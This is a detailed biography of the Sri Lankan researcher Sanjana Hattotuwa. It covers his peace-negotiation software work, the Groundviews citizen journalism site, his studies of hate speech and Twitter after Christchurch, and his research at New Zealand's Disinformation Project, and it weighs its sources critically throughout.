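# Sanjana Hattotuwa: a professional biography, from Groundviews to The Disinformation Project and after

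## Education, the 2002 peace talks and technology for peacebuilding

Sanjana Hattotuwa is a Sri Lankan researcher who works on media, conflict and disinformation. He started out at the Centre for Policy Alternatives (CPA), a research and advocacy organisation in Colombo, and from 2003 helped build software for multi-party talks on ending Sri Lanka's civil war. He then studied in Australia. In 2006 he founded Groundviews, a citizen journalism site, and became an adviser to the ICT4Peace Foundation in Switzerland. He later took a doctorate at the University of Otago in New Zealand and was research director of The Disinformation Project there until it closed in October 2024. Since then he has written on elections, digital identity and AI.

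Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the sharer's intent. Disinformation is such content spread on purpose to deceive or harm. If a party official invents a report of an attack to wreck a ceasefire, he is spreading disinformation, while a villager who believes the report and forwards it is passing on misinformation. Hattotuwa uses the term "information disorder" to cover both, along with related harms. The nearest idea in his papers from the peace-process years is the "spoiler", someone who sets out to derail talks.

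In the war, the Sri Lankan state fought the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), an armed group that wanted a separate Tamil state. The two sides signed a ceasefire in February 2002 and held six rounds of talks, mediated by Norway, before the LTTE pulled out in April 2003. Two more sessions in 2006 achieved little. In *Evaluation of the AED Peace Support Program (Phase III)*, a 2007 report for the US aid agency USAID, David Timberman judged that the ceasefire had effectively collapsed by early 2006. The ceasefire formally ended in January 2008, and the army defeated the LTTE in 2009.

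### Education

Hattotuwa went to S. Thomas' College in Mount Lavinia and read English at the University of Delhi, according to ODR.info, a website on online dispute resolution. The University of Queensland lists a bachelor's degree in English from the "University of New Delhi", presumably the same place. *Sanjana Hattotuwa* (2008), a profile from Ashoka, a network that supports social entrepreneurs, describes the Delhi years as "graduate studies". The degree was probably a bachelor's, since none of the three sources mentions a second one from Delhi.

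He went to Queensland as a Rotary World Peace Fellow in the class of 2004–2005. The fellowship led to an advanced master's in international relations and conflict resolution, which Ashoka dates to 2005. According to ODR.info, he received it with a Dean's Commendation. ODR.info places his Ashoka fellowship two years before his 2011 TED fellowship, but Ashoka, the better authority on its own fellows, gives 2008.

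### The One-Text software

After the official talks stopped, several Sri Lankan parties wanted another way to talk. One-Text Initiative's *Our story* lists the United National Party, the People's Alliance and the Sri Lanka Muslim Congress as the initiative's founders. The Tamil National Alliance and the peace secretariats of the government, the LTTE and the Muslim parties joined later, and CPA was a civil society partner. Hattotuwa worked on the technology at InfoShare, the new non-profit that supplied it.

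The initiative took its name from the one-text process, a way of negotiating in which all parties revise a single shared draft instead of trading rival proposals. Hattotuwa (2004), in *Untying the Gordian Knot*, describes how it was meant to run in Sri Lanka:

1. Process managers and technical experts draw out the issues and interests of every party.
2. The experts write a draft proposal and put it to the parties.
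3. The parties criticise it.
4. The experts redraft and resubmit, as many times as necessary.
5. The process stops when the parties believe the draft is the best they can do to meet everyone's interests.

Experts write the drafts so that all the parties can criticise them without damaging their working relationships, since attacking a rival's proposal also means attacking the rival. Hattotuwa also hoped that parties which disagreed about means would discover, while redrafting, that they shared some needs.

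InfoShare adapted Groove Workspace, a commercial program for small groups later renamed Groove Virtual Office, to run this at a distance. Each participant's computer held a copy of the shared space, and no central server stored it. Participants could work offline, and Groove synchronised their changes when they reconnected. People could therefore take part at different times and without being seen in a room together. Groove had strong built-in encryption, which mattered to politicians who feared leaks. Hattotuwa also saw a political advantage in having no central server, since no single body would control all the data in a peace process.

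Groove already had a "negotiations table" tool, but a one-text process needed something more specialised, so InfoShare built a set of forms for it. For each topic, a form first collected a summary of each party's position and its detailed proposals, giving every party equal prominence. It then opened a space where the negotiators could work towards one text.

In *Mediation in the Age of Algorithms* (2025), an essay for the International Catalan Institute for Peace (ICIP), Hattotuwa calls himself the platform's co-architect and describes further features, including exchange in several languages, a searchable archive, decision-support tools, maps of each party's position, and input from the diaspora, civil society and grassroots groups. The 2004 paper supports his account of the archive, since it says InfoShare ran a library of reports on the conflict and a repository on that year's general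 election. His account of the languages is less certain, because in 2004 he listed "inadequate vernacular content" and interfaces among the obstacles to this kind of work.

The interest in mapping went beyond a feature of the program. Hattotuwa (2005), in *Towards a new cartography*, argued that politicians had used the peace process for short-term gain and that its designers needed a running picture of who stood where. He borrowed a scheme that the researcher Geraldine Fitzpatrick had devised for collaborative software, the locales framework, and recast its five headings for peace talks:

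- the sites where parties meet and make themselves heard
- the institutions and grievances that surround those sites
- the views of individuals, who may be rigid on one issue and flexible on another
- the way relations shift over time
- the coexistence of several viewpoints in one place

He then filled in a table for Sri Lanka. Under individual views at the official talks, he listed the tension between the LTTE's dominance in the north-east and the government's attachment to a unitary state, the LTTE's failure to address the fears of Muslims in the region, and suspicions that the Norwegian facilitators were biased. He argued that a peace process is a "wicked problem", one that people come to understand only as they try out solutions, so the realistic aim was a good-enough map that its makers kept revising, not a finished or correct one.

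### When it ran, and what came of it

In the 2025 essay, Hattotuwa describes the software as "an integral part of the official ceasefire negotiations" in 2002. The other accounts point to a later date and a different setting. The Communication Initiative's *InfoShare*, a profile based on Hattotuwa's own emails, dates the organisation's launch to August 2003, while Timberman gives September. By then the LTTE had left the talks. Timberman dates the start of the One-Text process to late 2003, and the US Embassy in Colombo's *Sri Lanka* (2008), a diplomatic cable, dates it to 2004. Hattotuwa wrote in June 2004 that the work would be "offered" to the official negotiators. The software was therefore part of the peace process that the 2002 ceasefire opened, but it was built for a side channel after the main talks had failed.

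Timberman interviewed participants and staff in December 2006 and got the impression that Groove was "underutilized". Many of the party representatives could not or would not work electronically, and users seemed to have exchanged few texts. He did not blame InfoShare, whose job was to meet needs defined by others, chiefly Hannes Siebert, a foreign facilitator who had shaped the whole initiative. He concluded that USAID should make sure that technology suits the people who will use it.

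Siebert and Charles (2010), in *Talks for the sake of Talks; War for the sake of Peace*, describe a more productive process, with more than 89 "consensus" documents in the first two years. Siebert was a co-founder and Chanya Charles worked for the agency that channelled the American money, so neither is neutral. But Timberman had only a few days of interviews about a secretive process, and he acknowledged how little he could establish. The two accounts may be compatible, since One-Text also held face-to-face meetings and the document count does not show how many were developed in Groove.

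The accounts agree on the larger outcome. Siebert and Charles blame One-Text's failure to act as a safety net on its lack of workable links to the official process, along with mistrust and competing nationalisms. Timberman reports that hardly any official process remained for it to feed into, and quotes an observer who thought neither the government nor the LTTE wanted a common text. The JVP, a Sinhalese nationalist party, never joined One-Text. When the LTTE joined in May 2005, USAID had to withdraw its support. Timberman estimates that the dialogue, its successor body, InfoShare and a programme of visiting experts had cost about $1,125,000, roughly a quarter of it in honoraria to participants and researchers.

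Timberman called InfoShare perhaps the only "unambiguously successful" by-product of the process, because it went on to give technical help to other civil society groups. One-Text restarted in October 2007. The embassy cable describes senior politicians meeting monthly at a "Long Table", with smaller groups drafting documents for them to amend and agree.

The claim that all this was a first comes from Hattotuwa himself. In 2004 he called InfoShare "the only on-going experiment of its kind" in the world, and in 2025 he described the use of Groove as unprecedented. For the one-text work, the 2025 essay cites a 2013 paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation, which he was advising, so the paper is not independent confirmation. Timberman, an outsider, noted from Groove's website that Siebert had already used the program in the Balkans and the Middle East, so this was not Groove's first use in conflict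 work. The custom one-text forms may still have been new, but no independent account confirms it.

In the 2004 paper, Hattotuwa concluded that technology is at best a catalyst and warned that unequal access could create new divisions between communities. In a longer paper that December, excerpted in The Communication Initiative's *Daring to Dream*, he set out to examine Groove's strengths and weaknesses and complained that academic theory often did not hold up in the field.

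### From Groove to mobile phones

Hattotuwa's next line of work moved away from the desktop computer and into online dispute resolution (ODR), which is mediation or a similar process carried out with the help of information technology. ODR developed mainly around online shopping and internet domain names. By July 2004, at least 115 services had opened and had settled more than 1.5 million disputes, according to figures from his colleague Melissa Conley Tyler that Hattotuwa (2006) cited in *Transforming Landscapes*. He wanted to extend the field to ethnic conflict and the land disputes common in Sri Lankan villages.

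He and Conley Tyler had made the case in 2005, in the first issue of the *Asian Journal on Mediation*. According to The Communication Initiative's summary, *An Asian Perspective on Online Mediation*, they objected that personal computers need skills and maintenance that many communities lack, that English-only systems shut out most of the grassroots, and that proprietary standards can lock a peace process into unsuitable tools. Whether or not they had the One-Text software in mind, their objections to personal computers and proprietary standards applied to it, because Groove was a proprietary program for personal computers.

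Mobile phones looked better because people were already buying them. Hattotuwa wrote that Sri Lanka was gaining tens of thousands of mobile subscribers every quarter, that 91 per cent of people could read, that radios were everywhere, and that the country had thousands of trained mediators. He proposed using phones and community internet radio to reach villages, while still running the databases behind them on personal computers.

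Stanford Law School's *What would an SMS-based dispute resolution system look like?* describes his example of a land dispute. A mediator in the field maps the plot's boundaries with GPS, records the disputants' testimony on a phone and adds notes to the case file. Software searches for similar past cases and suggests options. A regional centre prints maps for the parties to view together. Once they settle, each receives a text message in their own language, with a voice message for those who cannot read.

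Hattotuwa conceded to sceptics that large areas had no coverage, calls could be expensive, and phones were not yet sophisticated enough for talks meant to stop violence. Some ODR practitioners replied that the field was not designed for problems of this kind, or that such hybrids were not feasible. He based his answer more on what people owned than on trials, and the only working service he cited was a Philippine scheme that used mobile messaging. Jackson (2025), in *Mapping Digital Pathways to Peace*, drew on more than 30 interviews about digital peacebuilding in Sri Lanka and found that two of Hattotuwa's worries, unequal access and language barriers, were still among the main obstacles.

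He also wrote about these ideas on a blog, *ICT for Peacebuilding*, which was running by February 2006. Colin Rule welcomed it in *ICT4Peace*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, and quoted Hattotuwa's description of the subject as "a fascinating and deeply frustrating field of work and study". In an early entry, Hattotuwa asked whether virtual worlds such as Second Life, which had their own property and social rules, would also need their own systems for handling disputes. He has since returned to the subject of mediation and technology, this time considering AI.

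### The ICT4Peace Foundation

Hattotuwa has been a Special Advisor since 2006 to the ICT4Peace Foundation, a Swiss organization that promotes information and communications technology (ICT) in peace and crisis work. The Foundation credits him with leading its work on technology for peacebuilding, humanitarian aid and peacekeeping. According to ODR.info, he has promoted such technology through the Foundation at the United Nations, in peacekeeping and in crisis information management, which means collecting information about an emergency and getting it to the people who must respond.

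This work was on a larger scale than One-Text, where he was building a tool for one set of negotiators. It is also harder to assess, because neither profile links him to a particular UN mission or system. In 2015 re:publica, a conference on digital society in Berlin, listed him among its speakers as the Foundation's Special Advisor. re:publica's *Sanjana Hattotuwa* lists the UN work on crisis information and peacekeeping as part of his work at the Foundation.

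## Groundviews and the Centre for Policy Alternatives

Hattotuwa opened Groundviews in November 2006, as Sri Lanka's ceasefire was giving way to open war. The site published citizen journalism, meaning reporting and comment by people not employed as journalists. Its first article was a situation report from Vakarai, near Batticaloa in the east, where about 25,000 civilians urgently needed food, medicine, shelter and clean water. In *A Digital Demos*, a newspaper column, Hattotuwa (2018) recalled that no newspaper of the time carried such updates in any language.

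### Why he started it

In its 2008 profile, Ashoka faulted both state and private media. Political parties competed for influence on the boards of broadcasters, and private outlets often answered government propaganda with equally extreme material. Each community had its favourite newspapers and stations, many of them nationalist, so people learned little about other communities' grievances.

Dissenting journalism was also dangerous. Ashoka cited reports of at least twelve unlawful killings of media workers since the beginning of 2006. Two had allegedly disappeared in the custody of the security forces. In the Global Voices interview *Groundviews from Sri Lanka* (2010), Groundviews co-editor Nigel Nugawela cited a Committee to Protect Journalists figure of around 18 journalists killed since 1992. The two counts are hard to compare because "media workers" is a wider group than journalists.

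The site's first "About" page, quoted in a Global Voices launch notice (2006), gave a more practical reason: aid organisations, UN bodies, journalists and Sri Lankans abroad had been asking for a better idea of conditions on the ground. The page credited the launch to a project called Voices of Reconciliation, whereas Hattotuwa's later accounts describe a more personal venture. Hattotuwa dated the launch to December in *The promise of citizen journalism*, an essay he wrote for openDemocracy about a month afterwards, but Global Voices had announced the site on 28 November.

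Groundviews belonged to the Centre for Policy Alternatives (CPA), which works on democratic governance and peace and publishes in Sinhala, Tamil and English. CPA marked its 25th anniversary in 2021, and its *Annual Report 2020* (2022) gives a staff of 51. According to the University of Queensland, Hattotuwa was a research associate at CPA before his fellowship in Queensland. By 2008 he was a senior researcher at CPA. He also headed a unit at InfoShare, the non-profit behind the negotiation software. In 2010 the Ford Foundation was paying for Groundviews, though Nugawela said the site had almost no overheads.

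### How the site worked

Groundviews was a blog with an editor. Anyone in Sri Lanka with an internet connection could submit a piece, and the site also approached authors directly. In the openDemocracy essay, Hattotuwa described the early writers as artists, activists, academics and young bloggers, few with any training in journalism. By 2010, according to Nugawela, the writers also included politicians, diplomats, senior civil servants and professional journalists who preferred Groundviews to the print media. By then the site carried a good deal that was not strictly citizen journalism.

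An editor approved every article and comment before it appeared, under guidelines that the site had published from the start. Hattotuwa did this alone until Nugawela joined in October 2009. Nugawela said they very rarely rejected an article, so they probably filtered mostly comments. Hattotuwa says the worst abuse he kept out during those years was often aimed at the Rajapaksas, the president's family, whom the site itself criticised. According to Groundviews' *2013 round up* (2013), the site published 142 articles that year. At his estimate of 2,000 words each, Hattotuwa had read more than 280,000 words, plus a larger volume of comments.

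Contributors could write under pseudonyms. Ashoka credits Hattotuwa with developing "a coding and encryption system" to keep their identities confidential, but does not explain how it worked. Writers still had to trust the editors, who vetted anonymous pieces like all others. Newspapers often reprinted the site's editorials with "Groundviews" as the byline, so writers could appear in print without being identified. Some leading papers reprinted articles without crediting the site, according to Nugawela.

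The plan for three languages did not last. Ashoka described a trilingual project in 2008 and argued that publishing in Sinhala and Tamil had widened the readership considerably. In a 2013 interview with WAN-IFRA, an international association of news publishers, Hattotuwa said that a trilingual site "quickly became very difficult to manage", so he played to his strength and it became English-only. Sinhala publishing continued at Vikalpa, a partner site also hosted by CPA. Vikalpa used fonts based on Unicode, a common text-encoding standard, so that its Sinhala would display on as many computers and phones as possible. Ashoka treated the two sites as parts of one project, which may explain why it described more multilingual publishing than Hattotuwa did. Neither account mentions a separate Tamil site.

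### The readers

Ashoka reports that Groundviews received close to 1 million hits from April 2007 to March 2008 and was attracting over 700 page views a day at the time of its profile. At 700 a day, a year would bring 255,500 page views, about a quarter of the number of hits.

The two figures measure different things. A web server records a hit each time a browser requests a file, and a single page may consist of a text file, a style sheet and several pictures, so opening it once counts as one page view but several hits. About four hits per page view is plausible for a blog of the period, so the figures are compatible. Page views are the better guide to readership, although one reader may account for many of them.

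About 32 per cent of readers were in Sri Lanka, 17 per cent in the United States and 12 per cent in Britain. The large overseas readership was partly intended, because the site was meant for the children and grandchildren of emigrants as well as for policymakers in Colombo, journalists and activists.

Traffic grew quickly from this small base. Nugawela reported 118,671 page views in January 2010, or about 3,800 a day, though that was the month of a presidential election. He also said that the US Library of Congress had archived the site.

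### The end of the war and after

Lasantha Wickrematunge, the editor of a Sunday newspaper and a critic of the government, was murdered in January 2009. That March his widow asked Groundviews to publish a letter to the head of the police about his death. According to Nugawela, she said no newspaper in the country would print it in full.

After the army's victory in May, the government held around 300,000 displaced people in camps. Global Voices' *Stories about Disaster from July, 2009* (2009) records that Groundviews published an eyewitness account from one camp that July. In mid-August, heavy rain flooded Menik Farm, the largest camp. Groundviews ran pictures that someone inside had secretly taken on a mobile phone, and drew on a witness's Twitter updates. Nugawela said that Groundviews was the only media site to report the flooding, and that the BBC and the *New York Times* republished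 its material. UN figures on ReliefWeb, a humanitarian information service, confirm the flood itself, with up to 1,925 shelters damaged or destroyed in the worst-hit zone.

In the 2010 election the editors used Twitter to report from around the hotel where the opposition candidate, Sarath Fonseka, was staying. They also debunked a rumour that the elections commissioner had been arrested. By the end of that year, governance, rights and democracy had replaced the war and the LTTE as the main topics, according to Groundviews' *Top 20 posts on Sri Lanka over 2010* (2010). The site returned to the war on anniversaries, with a special edition in May 2010 and another set of essays in 2014. Hattotuwa told the 2014 contributors that they could write on any subject. In 2013 the site marked thirty years since the anti-Tamil pogrom of July 1983 with a project that included an exhibition in Colombo.

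Hattotuwa told WAN-IFRA that the site had also covered high-level corruption, the president's family, and allegations of war crimes and the use of cluster bombs. He said the mainstream media could not or would not report these stories.

### Blocking and criticism

On 20 June 2011, broadband customers of Sri Lanka Telecom, the state-owned provider, could not open Groundviews for more than eight hours. Sri Lanka Brief's *Restriction of Content on the Internet in Sri Lanka*, an extract from a CPA report, says this was the first time a Sri Lankan provider had cut off access to the site. Vikalpa and the local site of Transparency International, the anti-corruption group, were also unavailable on that network then. Groundviews still opened on two rival networks. The head of the telecommunications regulator said the only news site his agency had blocked in the past year was Lanka eNews, under a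 court order.

Hattotuwa did not believe the outage was an accident. In a message printed in CPJ's *Sri Lanka's Groundviews back online after takedown* (2011), he suggested that it might have been a dry run, a warning, or someone who "flipped a switch" without orders. The International Federation of Journalists' *Online News Portals Temporarily Blocked in Sri Lanka* described the cause as unclear. The pattern of outages favours Hattotuwa's view. A fault at CPA might have taken down its own two sites, but it would not easily explain why Transparency International's went down too, or why the other networks were unaffected. It is still not known who gave the order, if anyone did.

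The editors had registered the site outside Sri Lanka as a precaution against blocking. This made it harder for the government to seize the web address, but local internet providers could still block the site.

Other outlets fared much worse. Arsonists gutted most of the Lanka eNews building in January 2011, and its cartoonist Prageeth Eknaligoda had been missing since January 2010, according to Reporters Without Borders. Sri Lankan internet providers had blocked TamilNet, a news site that the government regarded as an LTTE mouthpiece, since 2007. CPJ was surprised that Groundviews had kept running. Hattotuwa told WAN-IFRA that the site may have survived because it had published its editorial rules and refused anything that broke them, but he said that this kind of journalism brought no immunity.

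Hattotuwa himself made the harshest criticism of Groundviews on record. In the second half of 2009, he offered a then-coveted high-definition video camera as a prize to anyone who sent him footage of daily life inside Menik Farm. He wanted to document conditions there, but the offer encouraged people who were already suffering to take a grave risk for a camera. He later wrote of the "sheer violence" of the request. By his account, the ridicule that followed damaged the site's reputation so badly that it nearly had to close.

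Hostility from readers changed after the war. Hattotuwa recalls that the most hateful comments targeted Muslims, and people who seemed to side with them, in the years leading up to the anti-Muslim riots at Aluthgama in June 2014. In late 2017 he noticed a new group of Twitter accounts attacking the site's posts. He wrote in a blog post on Kottu, a site that collects links to Sri Lankan blogs, that all of them also heavily promoted Namal Rajapaksa, a member of parliament and son of the former president. This suggested a political campaign but did not establish who ran the accounts.

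### Studying hate speech on Facebook

CPA also researched the anti-Muslim material. In 2013 Hattotuwa looked at about four extremist groups on Facebook and warned that their hatred could spill over into violence like that of July 1983. A larger study followed in September 2014, with Shilpa Samaratunge as lead author. *Liking violence* (Samaratunge and Hattotuwa 2014) examined 20 Facebook pages run by Sinhala-Buddhist extremists and selected for their content, activity and number of likes.

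They focused mainly on an attack on a Muslim prayer centre in Grandpass, Colombo, on 10 August 2013. They collected public posts from the two weeks before and the two weeks after the attack, saved the anti-Muslim content, and translated the first ten comments on each post. They also included some posts from around the time of the Aluthgama riots, in which four people were reported killed and about 80 seriously injured.

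To sort the material, they used a framework by the legal scholar Susan Benesch. Hate speech covers a wide range of attacks on a group. Dangerous speech is the part of it that has a reasonable chance of setting off or worsening violence by one group against another. Benesch judges the danger by five things:

- the speaker
- the audience
- the content
- the social and historical setting
- the means of transmission

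An insult from an obscure account in a quiet month may therefore be hateful but not dangerous, while the same words from a respected monk just after a riot could be both.

Samaratunge and Hattotuwa found that the pages openly carried material that broke Facebook's rules. Nearly all of it was in Sinhala, including the captions on pictures and videos, and Facebook's moderation worked best in English. Removal often achieved little, because administrators reopened banned pages under new names and their core followers moved with them. The pages' following was growing most notably among people aged 18 to 24. Samaratunge and Hattotuwa did not ask for new laws, arguing that Sri Lanka already had penalties for deliberately wounding religious feelings but that the authorities applied them selectively or not at all. They put more hope in teaching people to judge what they read online.

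The study does not claim that the posts caused the attacks, and Hattotuwa acknowledged in his introduction that there was little evidence so far of online content leading to physical violence. The study's design could not have produced such evidence. The sample was limited to pages that were already extreme and popular, so it shows what such pages contained but not how common hate speech was on Sri Lankan Facebook. The study covered only Facebook, partly because past posts were easier to collect there than on Twitter.

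CPA called the report the first in Sri Lanka on hate and dangerous speech online, and by March 2016 it had published two more in the same series. In early 2018, after anti-Muslim riots, the government declared a state of emergency and blocked access to Facebook. The company commissioned an outside assessment of its role. The *Sri Lanka HRIA Executive Summary* concluded that rumours on the platform "may have contributed to offline violence", a danger CPA had identified years earlier. It did not say that Facebook posts had caused the riots. Facebook apologised in 2020, NDTV reported.

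### Awards, fellowships and the claim to be first

Groundviews won an Award of Excellence from the Boston-based Society for New Communications Research in December 2007. It also won a Manthan Award for South Asia in 2009, according to the Digital Knowledge Centre's *Groundviews*, an Indian listing of digital projects. Ashoka elected Hattotuwa a fellow in 2008, largely for his work on Groundviews.

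TED (2010) named Hattotuwa one of 23 fellows for its July 2010 conference in Oxford, and the ICT4Peace Foundation (2010) announced his selection that May. ODR.info dates the fellowship to 2011, which is a year late. Fellows received training in public speaking, gave a short talk and joined a private network.

Many biographical notes, including those from re:publica and Point, a conference in Sarajevo, call Groundviews Sri Lanka's first citizen journalism website. The Digital Knowledge Centre also does, but its listing gives Hattotuwa as the contact and shares whole sentences with Nugawela's interview, so it probably came from the site's own publicity. Global Voices (2016) called Groundviews the "first of its kind" when announcing a partnership with it, but in 2006 had called it only a new initiative. Hattotuwa's own early claim was narrower: that Groundviews was the first trilingual site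 of this kind.

The blog aggregator Kottu weakens the broader claim that Groundviews was the "first citizen journalism website". Global Voices' *Sri Lanka a 1000 days of Kottu* (2008) put Kottu's age at roughly 1,000 days in January 2008, so it started around April 2005, about a year and a half before Groundviews. Sri Lankans who were not professional journalists were therefore already publishing online, and readers could find them in one place. If any of those bloggers reported or commented on public affairs, they were doing citizen journalism. Groundviews may well have been the first Sri Lankan site to commission, edit and publish such work under a common set of rules, but the evidence does not support the broader claim.

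### Handing over

The date of his departure is also uncertain. A biographical note at GlobalDev, a development research blog, says that he curated Groundviews until June 2020. But in Groundviews (2018), a farewell note published that February, he announced that Raisa Wickrematunge had taken over as editor-in-chief, with Amalini de Sayrah as co-editor. He was about to leave Sri Lanka for a doctorate on social media and politics, and wrote that after running the site every day for eleven years, he would follow it "as a reader instead of an Editor". The farewell note is better evidence for when he gave up the editorship, because he wrote it at the time. He may have kept some other role until 2020, but the GlobalDev note does not mention one.

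## The Otago doctorate and The Disinformation Project

Hattotuwa started his doctorate in March 2018 at the University of Otago's National Centre for Peace and Conflict Studies in Dunedin. Kevin Clements, the centre's founding director, had supervised his master's degree in Queensland. Clements and Ben Schonthal, another of his former teachers, supervised the thesis, *Liking hate? Social media, politics, and conflict in Sri Lanka*. Hattotuwa finished it in 2021, according to a University of Otago profile.

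### The thesis

Hattotuwa studied Facebook and Twitter posts around four major political events in Sri Lanka between 2018 and the end of 2019. ICT4Peace did not name the events when it announced the degree. One must be the Easter Sunday bombings of April 2019, because he compared two terrorist attacks a month apart, and the other was the shooting at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March. He used only Twitter posts for Christchurch. The four probably also include the anti-Muslim riots around Digana in March 2018 and the constitutional crisis later that year, when the president tried to replace the prime minister, because he wrote about both during the doctorate.

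He used the comparison to ask how far a country's politics and media shape what people post on the same platform. He had some reason to expect a difference, because leaders in the two countries had responded differently to similar hatred. In a newspaper column of 20 March 2019, later reprinted in *The nature of disinformation and nurture of democratic responses* (Hattotuwa, 2021), he praised New Zealand's leaders for denouncing extremism without blaming a community, and contrasted them with politicians in Sri Lanka. He also thought that much of the killer's manifesto resembled the anti-Muslim rhetoric of extremist Sinhala-Buddhist monks. Two attacks give only weak support for a general conclusion, though, since the countries also differ in language, Twitter use and who attacked whom.

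His main finding was that where democracy was already decaying, toxic social media posts contributed to offline violence, but people also used the same platforms to resist peacefully and criticise those in power. The claim about violence goes further than his 2014 study of Facebook pages, in which he conceded that there was little evidence of online content leading to physical violence. To support this causal claim, he would need to link particular posts to particular attacks. ICT4Peace reported his conclusion without that evidence or his sample sizes.

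In a 2019 column, reposted by the blog Peace for the World (2019), Hattotuwa objected to explanations that gave social media only one role. Senior journalists were crediting it with defeating the attempted constitutional coup, while others, including *New York Times* reporters, had stressed its part in the Digana riots. He thought each account was partly true but too simple.

This is also why he thinks counts alone are misleading. Suppose a monk posts a video attacking Muslims and a thousand people share it. Some may be sharing it to condemn him, but the total includes every share. To tell the difference, a researcher has to read the posts, know the language and know who is speaking. Hattotuwa therefore used mixed-methods research, which combines counts from large data sets with close reading of individual items.

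### Twitter after Christchurch

Within days of the Christchurch attack, Hattotuwa had examined nearly 85,000 tweets from the first 24 hours in a mostly quantitative first study. He followed five trending hashtags, including #christchurchshooting, according to Scoop, a New Zealand news site that published the results that month. He would have missed anyone who wrote about the attack without those hashtags. He found the mood overwhelmingly supportive of Muslims, in what the ICT4Peace Foundation's version calls a "cursory top-level study".

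Richardson et al. (2024), in *Hypocrite affective and argumentative engagement on Twitter*, sampled more than 3 million tweets from the month after the attack and focused on the 1,000 most retweeted. They found condolences in 205 and support for survivors in 121, so at most a third of these tweets offered either. The others were not necessarily hostile, and the two samples differ too much for either set of findings to refute the other. Richardson and colleagues also shared Hattotuwa's doubts about counting, and asked whether some people had expressed support to serve a political agenda.

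Hattotuwa's larger study used data from Twitter itself. He and Clements developed the proposal in August 2019, and the ICT4Peace Foundation called the resulting partnership the first of its kind in New Zealand. The University of Otago says he was the first person to investigate the use of Twitter after the attacks, and ties this to the Twitter grant. But *Anti-Muslim Disinformation on Twitter after the Christchurch Mosque Attacks* (Vousden-Dishington, 2019), research for the Anti-Defamation League, an American anti-hate organisation, was published in June 2019, two months before the proposal. Only Hattotuwa's quick study in March came earlier.

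### How The Disinformation Project began

Kate Hannah, a cultural historian of science and technology, founded The Disinformation Project in February 2020 to study false information about COVID-19. It began inside Te Pūnaha Matatini, a research centre for complex systems at the University of Auckland. By its own account, the project later became an independent group funded by client fees, which also paid for its free work and public reports.

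The change seems to have happened around the middle of 2022. *The murmuration of information disorders* (Hannah, Hattotuwa and Taylor, 2022), a working paper on the occupation of New Zealand's Parliament grounds published that May, still listed Te Pūnaha Matatini and a centre at Victoria University of Wellington as affiliations. In June the project signed a government contract in its own name.

Hattotuwa worked at The Disinformation Project from July 2021 until October 2024. He was its research director, though perhaps not from the start, since the University of Otago says he worked for the project before taking that post. By then he had moved back to Sri Lanka. He said the time difference made it somewhat easier to study New Zealand's social media.

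Hattotuwa did not think New Zealand's strong institutions protected it from disinformation. In slides for a talk, *The shadow play of disinformation*, he called high trust the country's "hamartia", the fatal flaw of a tragic hero. He argued that people used to trusting what they hear may confuse trust with truth.

### From collection to publication

Judging by the project's website and reports, the work went roughly as follows:

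1. The researchers started with pages and channels that spread false claims about COVID-19. They added a new one only when a page or channel already on the list pointed to it, a technique called snowball sampling.
2. Every day they collected public material from Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, YouTube, the messaging app Telegram and smaller platforms, using software and manual searches.
3. They counted followers, video views and interactions, and sometimes compared the totals with those of mainstream media pages.
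4. They read material for its themes and language, and followed stories as they moved between groups.
5. They presented the results in confidential reports, public papers and interviews.

Snowball sampling is useful for finding a network but makes its growth hard to measure. A July 2022 report that the project wrote for the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) shows the problem. DPMC released the report under the Official Information Act, New Zealand's freedom-of-information law, with its *Official Information Act request relating to Interactions and engagements* (2023). The Telegram channels the project followed had 44,267 subscribers in September 2021 and 380,000 by July 2022, when it was following 161 channels. Some of that rise may have come from adding channels to the list.

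The project acknowledged that it had no feasible and ethical way to remove duplicates. If the average follower subscribed to ten of the channels, 380,000 subscriptions would represent 38,000 people, some of whom might be outside New Zealand.

### The Parliament occupation

On 8 February 2022, protesters against vaccine mandates occupied the grounds of Parliament in Wellington. They stayed until 2 March, when police removed them amid fires and violence. *The murmuration of information disorders* was the project's account of what had happened online. It also appeared in *Pacific Journalism Review*.

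Hannah and colleagues drew on data from tens of millions of posts and comments on Facebook and its sister platforms, tens of thousands of tweets and Telegram messages, and hundreds of hours of livestreams. Three researchers could have read only a tiny part of this, and they did not explain how they chose that part.

Their most striking numbers came from Facebook, where they compared interactions on the misinformation and disinformation pages they followed with those on mainstream media pages:

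| Date | Misinformation and disinformation pages | Mainstream media pages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | 252,917 | 230,624 |
| 2 March | 357,089 | 247,620 |

They had never seen the first group ahead before. On 2 March, a dozen accounts generated 73 per cent of the interactions on the misinformation and disinformation side. On Telegram, total subscriptions to about 140 accounts rose from 243,341 to 353,377 between 31 December and 4 March, an increase of 45 per cent. Hannah and colleagues put the increase in the two weeks to 11 February at nearly 27,000, but their figures give 36,740.

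The close reading revealed details that the totals could not. The convoy's official channels urged people to stay calm and respect the police, while other influential accounts encouraged violence. The researchers also examined screenshots that blamed left-wing "Antifa" activists for the fires, and found that the like and comment counts did not match the times shown and that the images had been doctored.

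They also concluded that false claims about vaccines had served as a "Trojan Horse" for far-right ideas, as they had warned in November 2021. They had evidence that the content changed but did not measure whether the followers' beliefs changed with it.

An interaction is a like or other reaction, a comment or a share, so an angry reply counts as much as an approving one. The comparison also leaves out television, radio and the news organisations' own websites. Because the researchers classified whole pages, a page's total could include interactions with true posts.

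Some public accounts of the findings left out these limits. According to the Science Media Centre, Hannah told a radio station that "more people were watching disinformation accounts than were watching mainstream media". The paper supports this only for video views on Facebook on particular days, and one person can account for many views. The 1News headline on Parker (2022), *'Dozen' created 73% of disinformation during Parliament protest*, applied a figure for one day to the whole protest and confused the audience's reactions with the disinformation itself. Scimex's summary for journalists, *NZ's "disinformation dozen" drove three-quarters of fake news chatter*, correctly gave the figure as a share of interactions on the final day.

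### The free speech objections

The Free Speech Union, a New Zealand campaign group, celebrated the project's closure. In the union's *A win for free speech* (2024), chief executive Jonathan Ayling accused the project of hiding weak ideas behind difficult language. He traced the word "disinformation" to Stalin and argued that it easily becomes an excuse to ban opinions that some people dislike.

The complaint about language is fair. Hannah and colleagues wrote of "new irrigation patterns around the seed and spread of content" where they meant that material was spreading in new ways. In DPMC (2022), officials called the project's report on misogyny "lengthy and discursive" and summarised it for their minister instead of attaching it. Ayling mocked the word "infodemic", but the project did not invent it, and its July 2022 report cited the World Health Organization for it. The origin of the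 word "disinformation" does not affect whether the project's findings were right. Ayling also attributed claims of "trans-genocide" to the project without giving a source.

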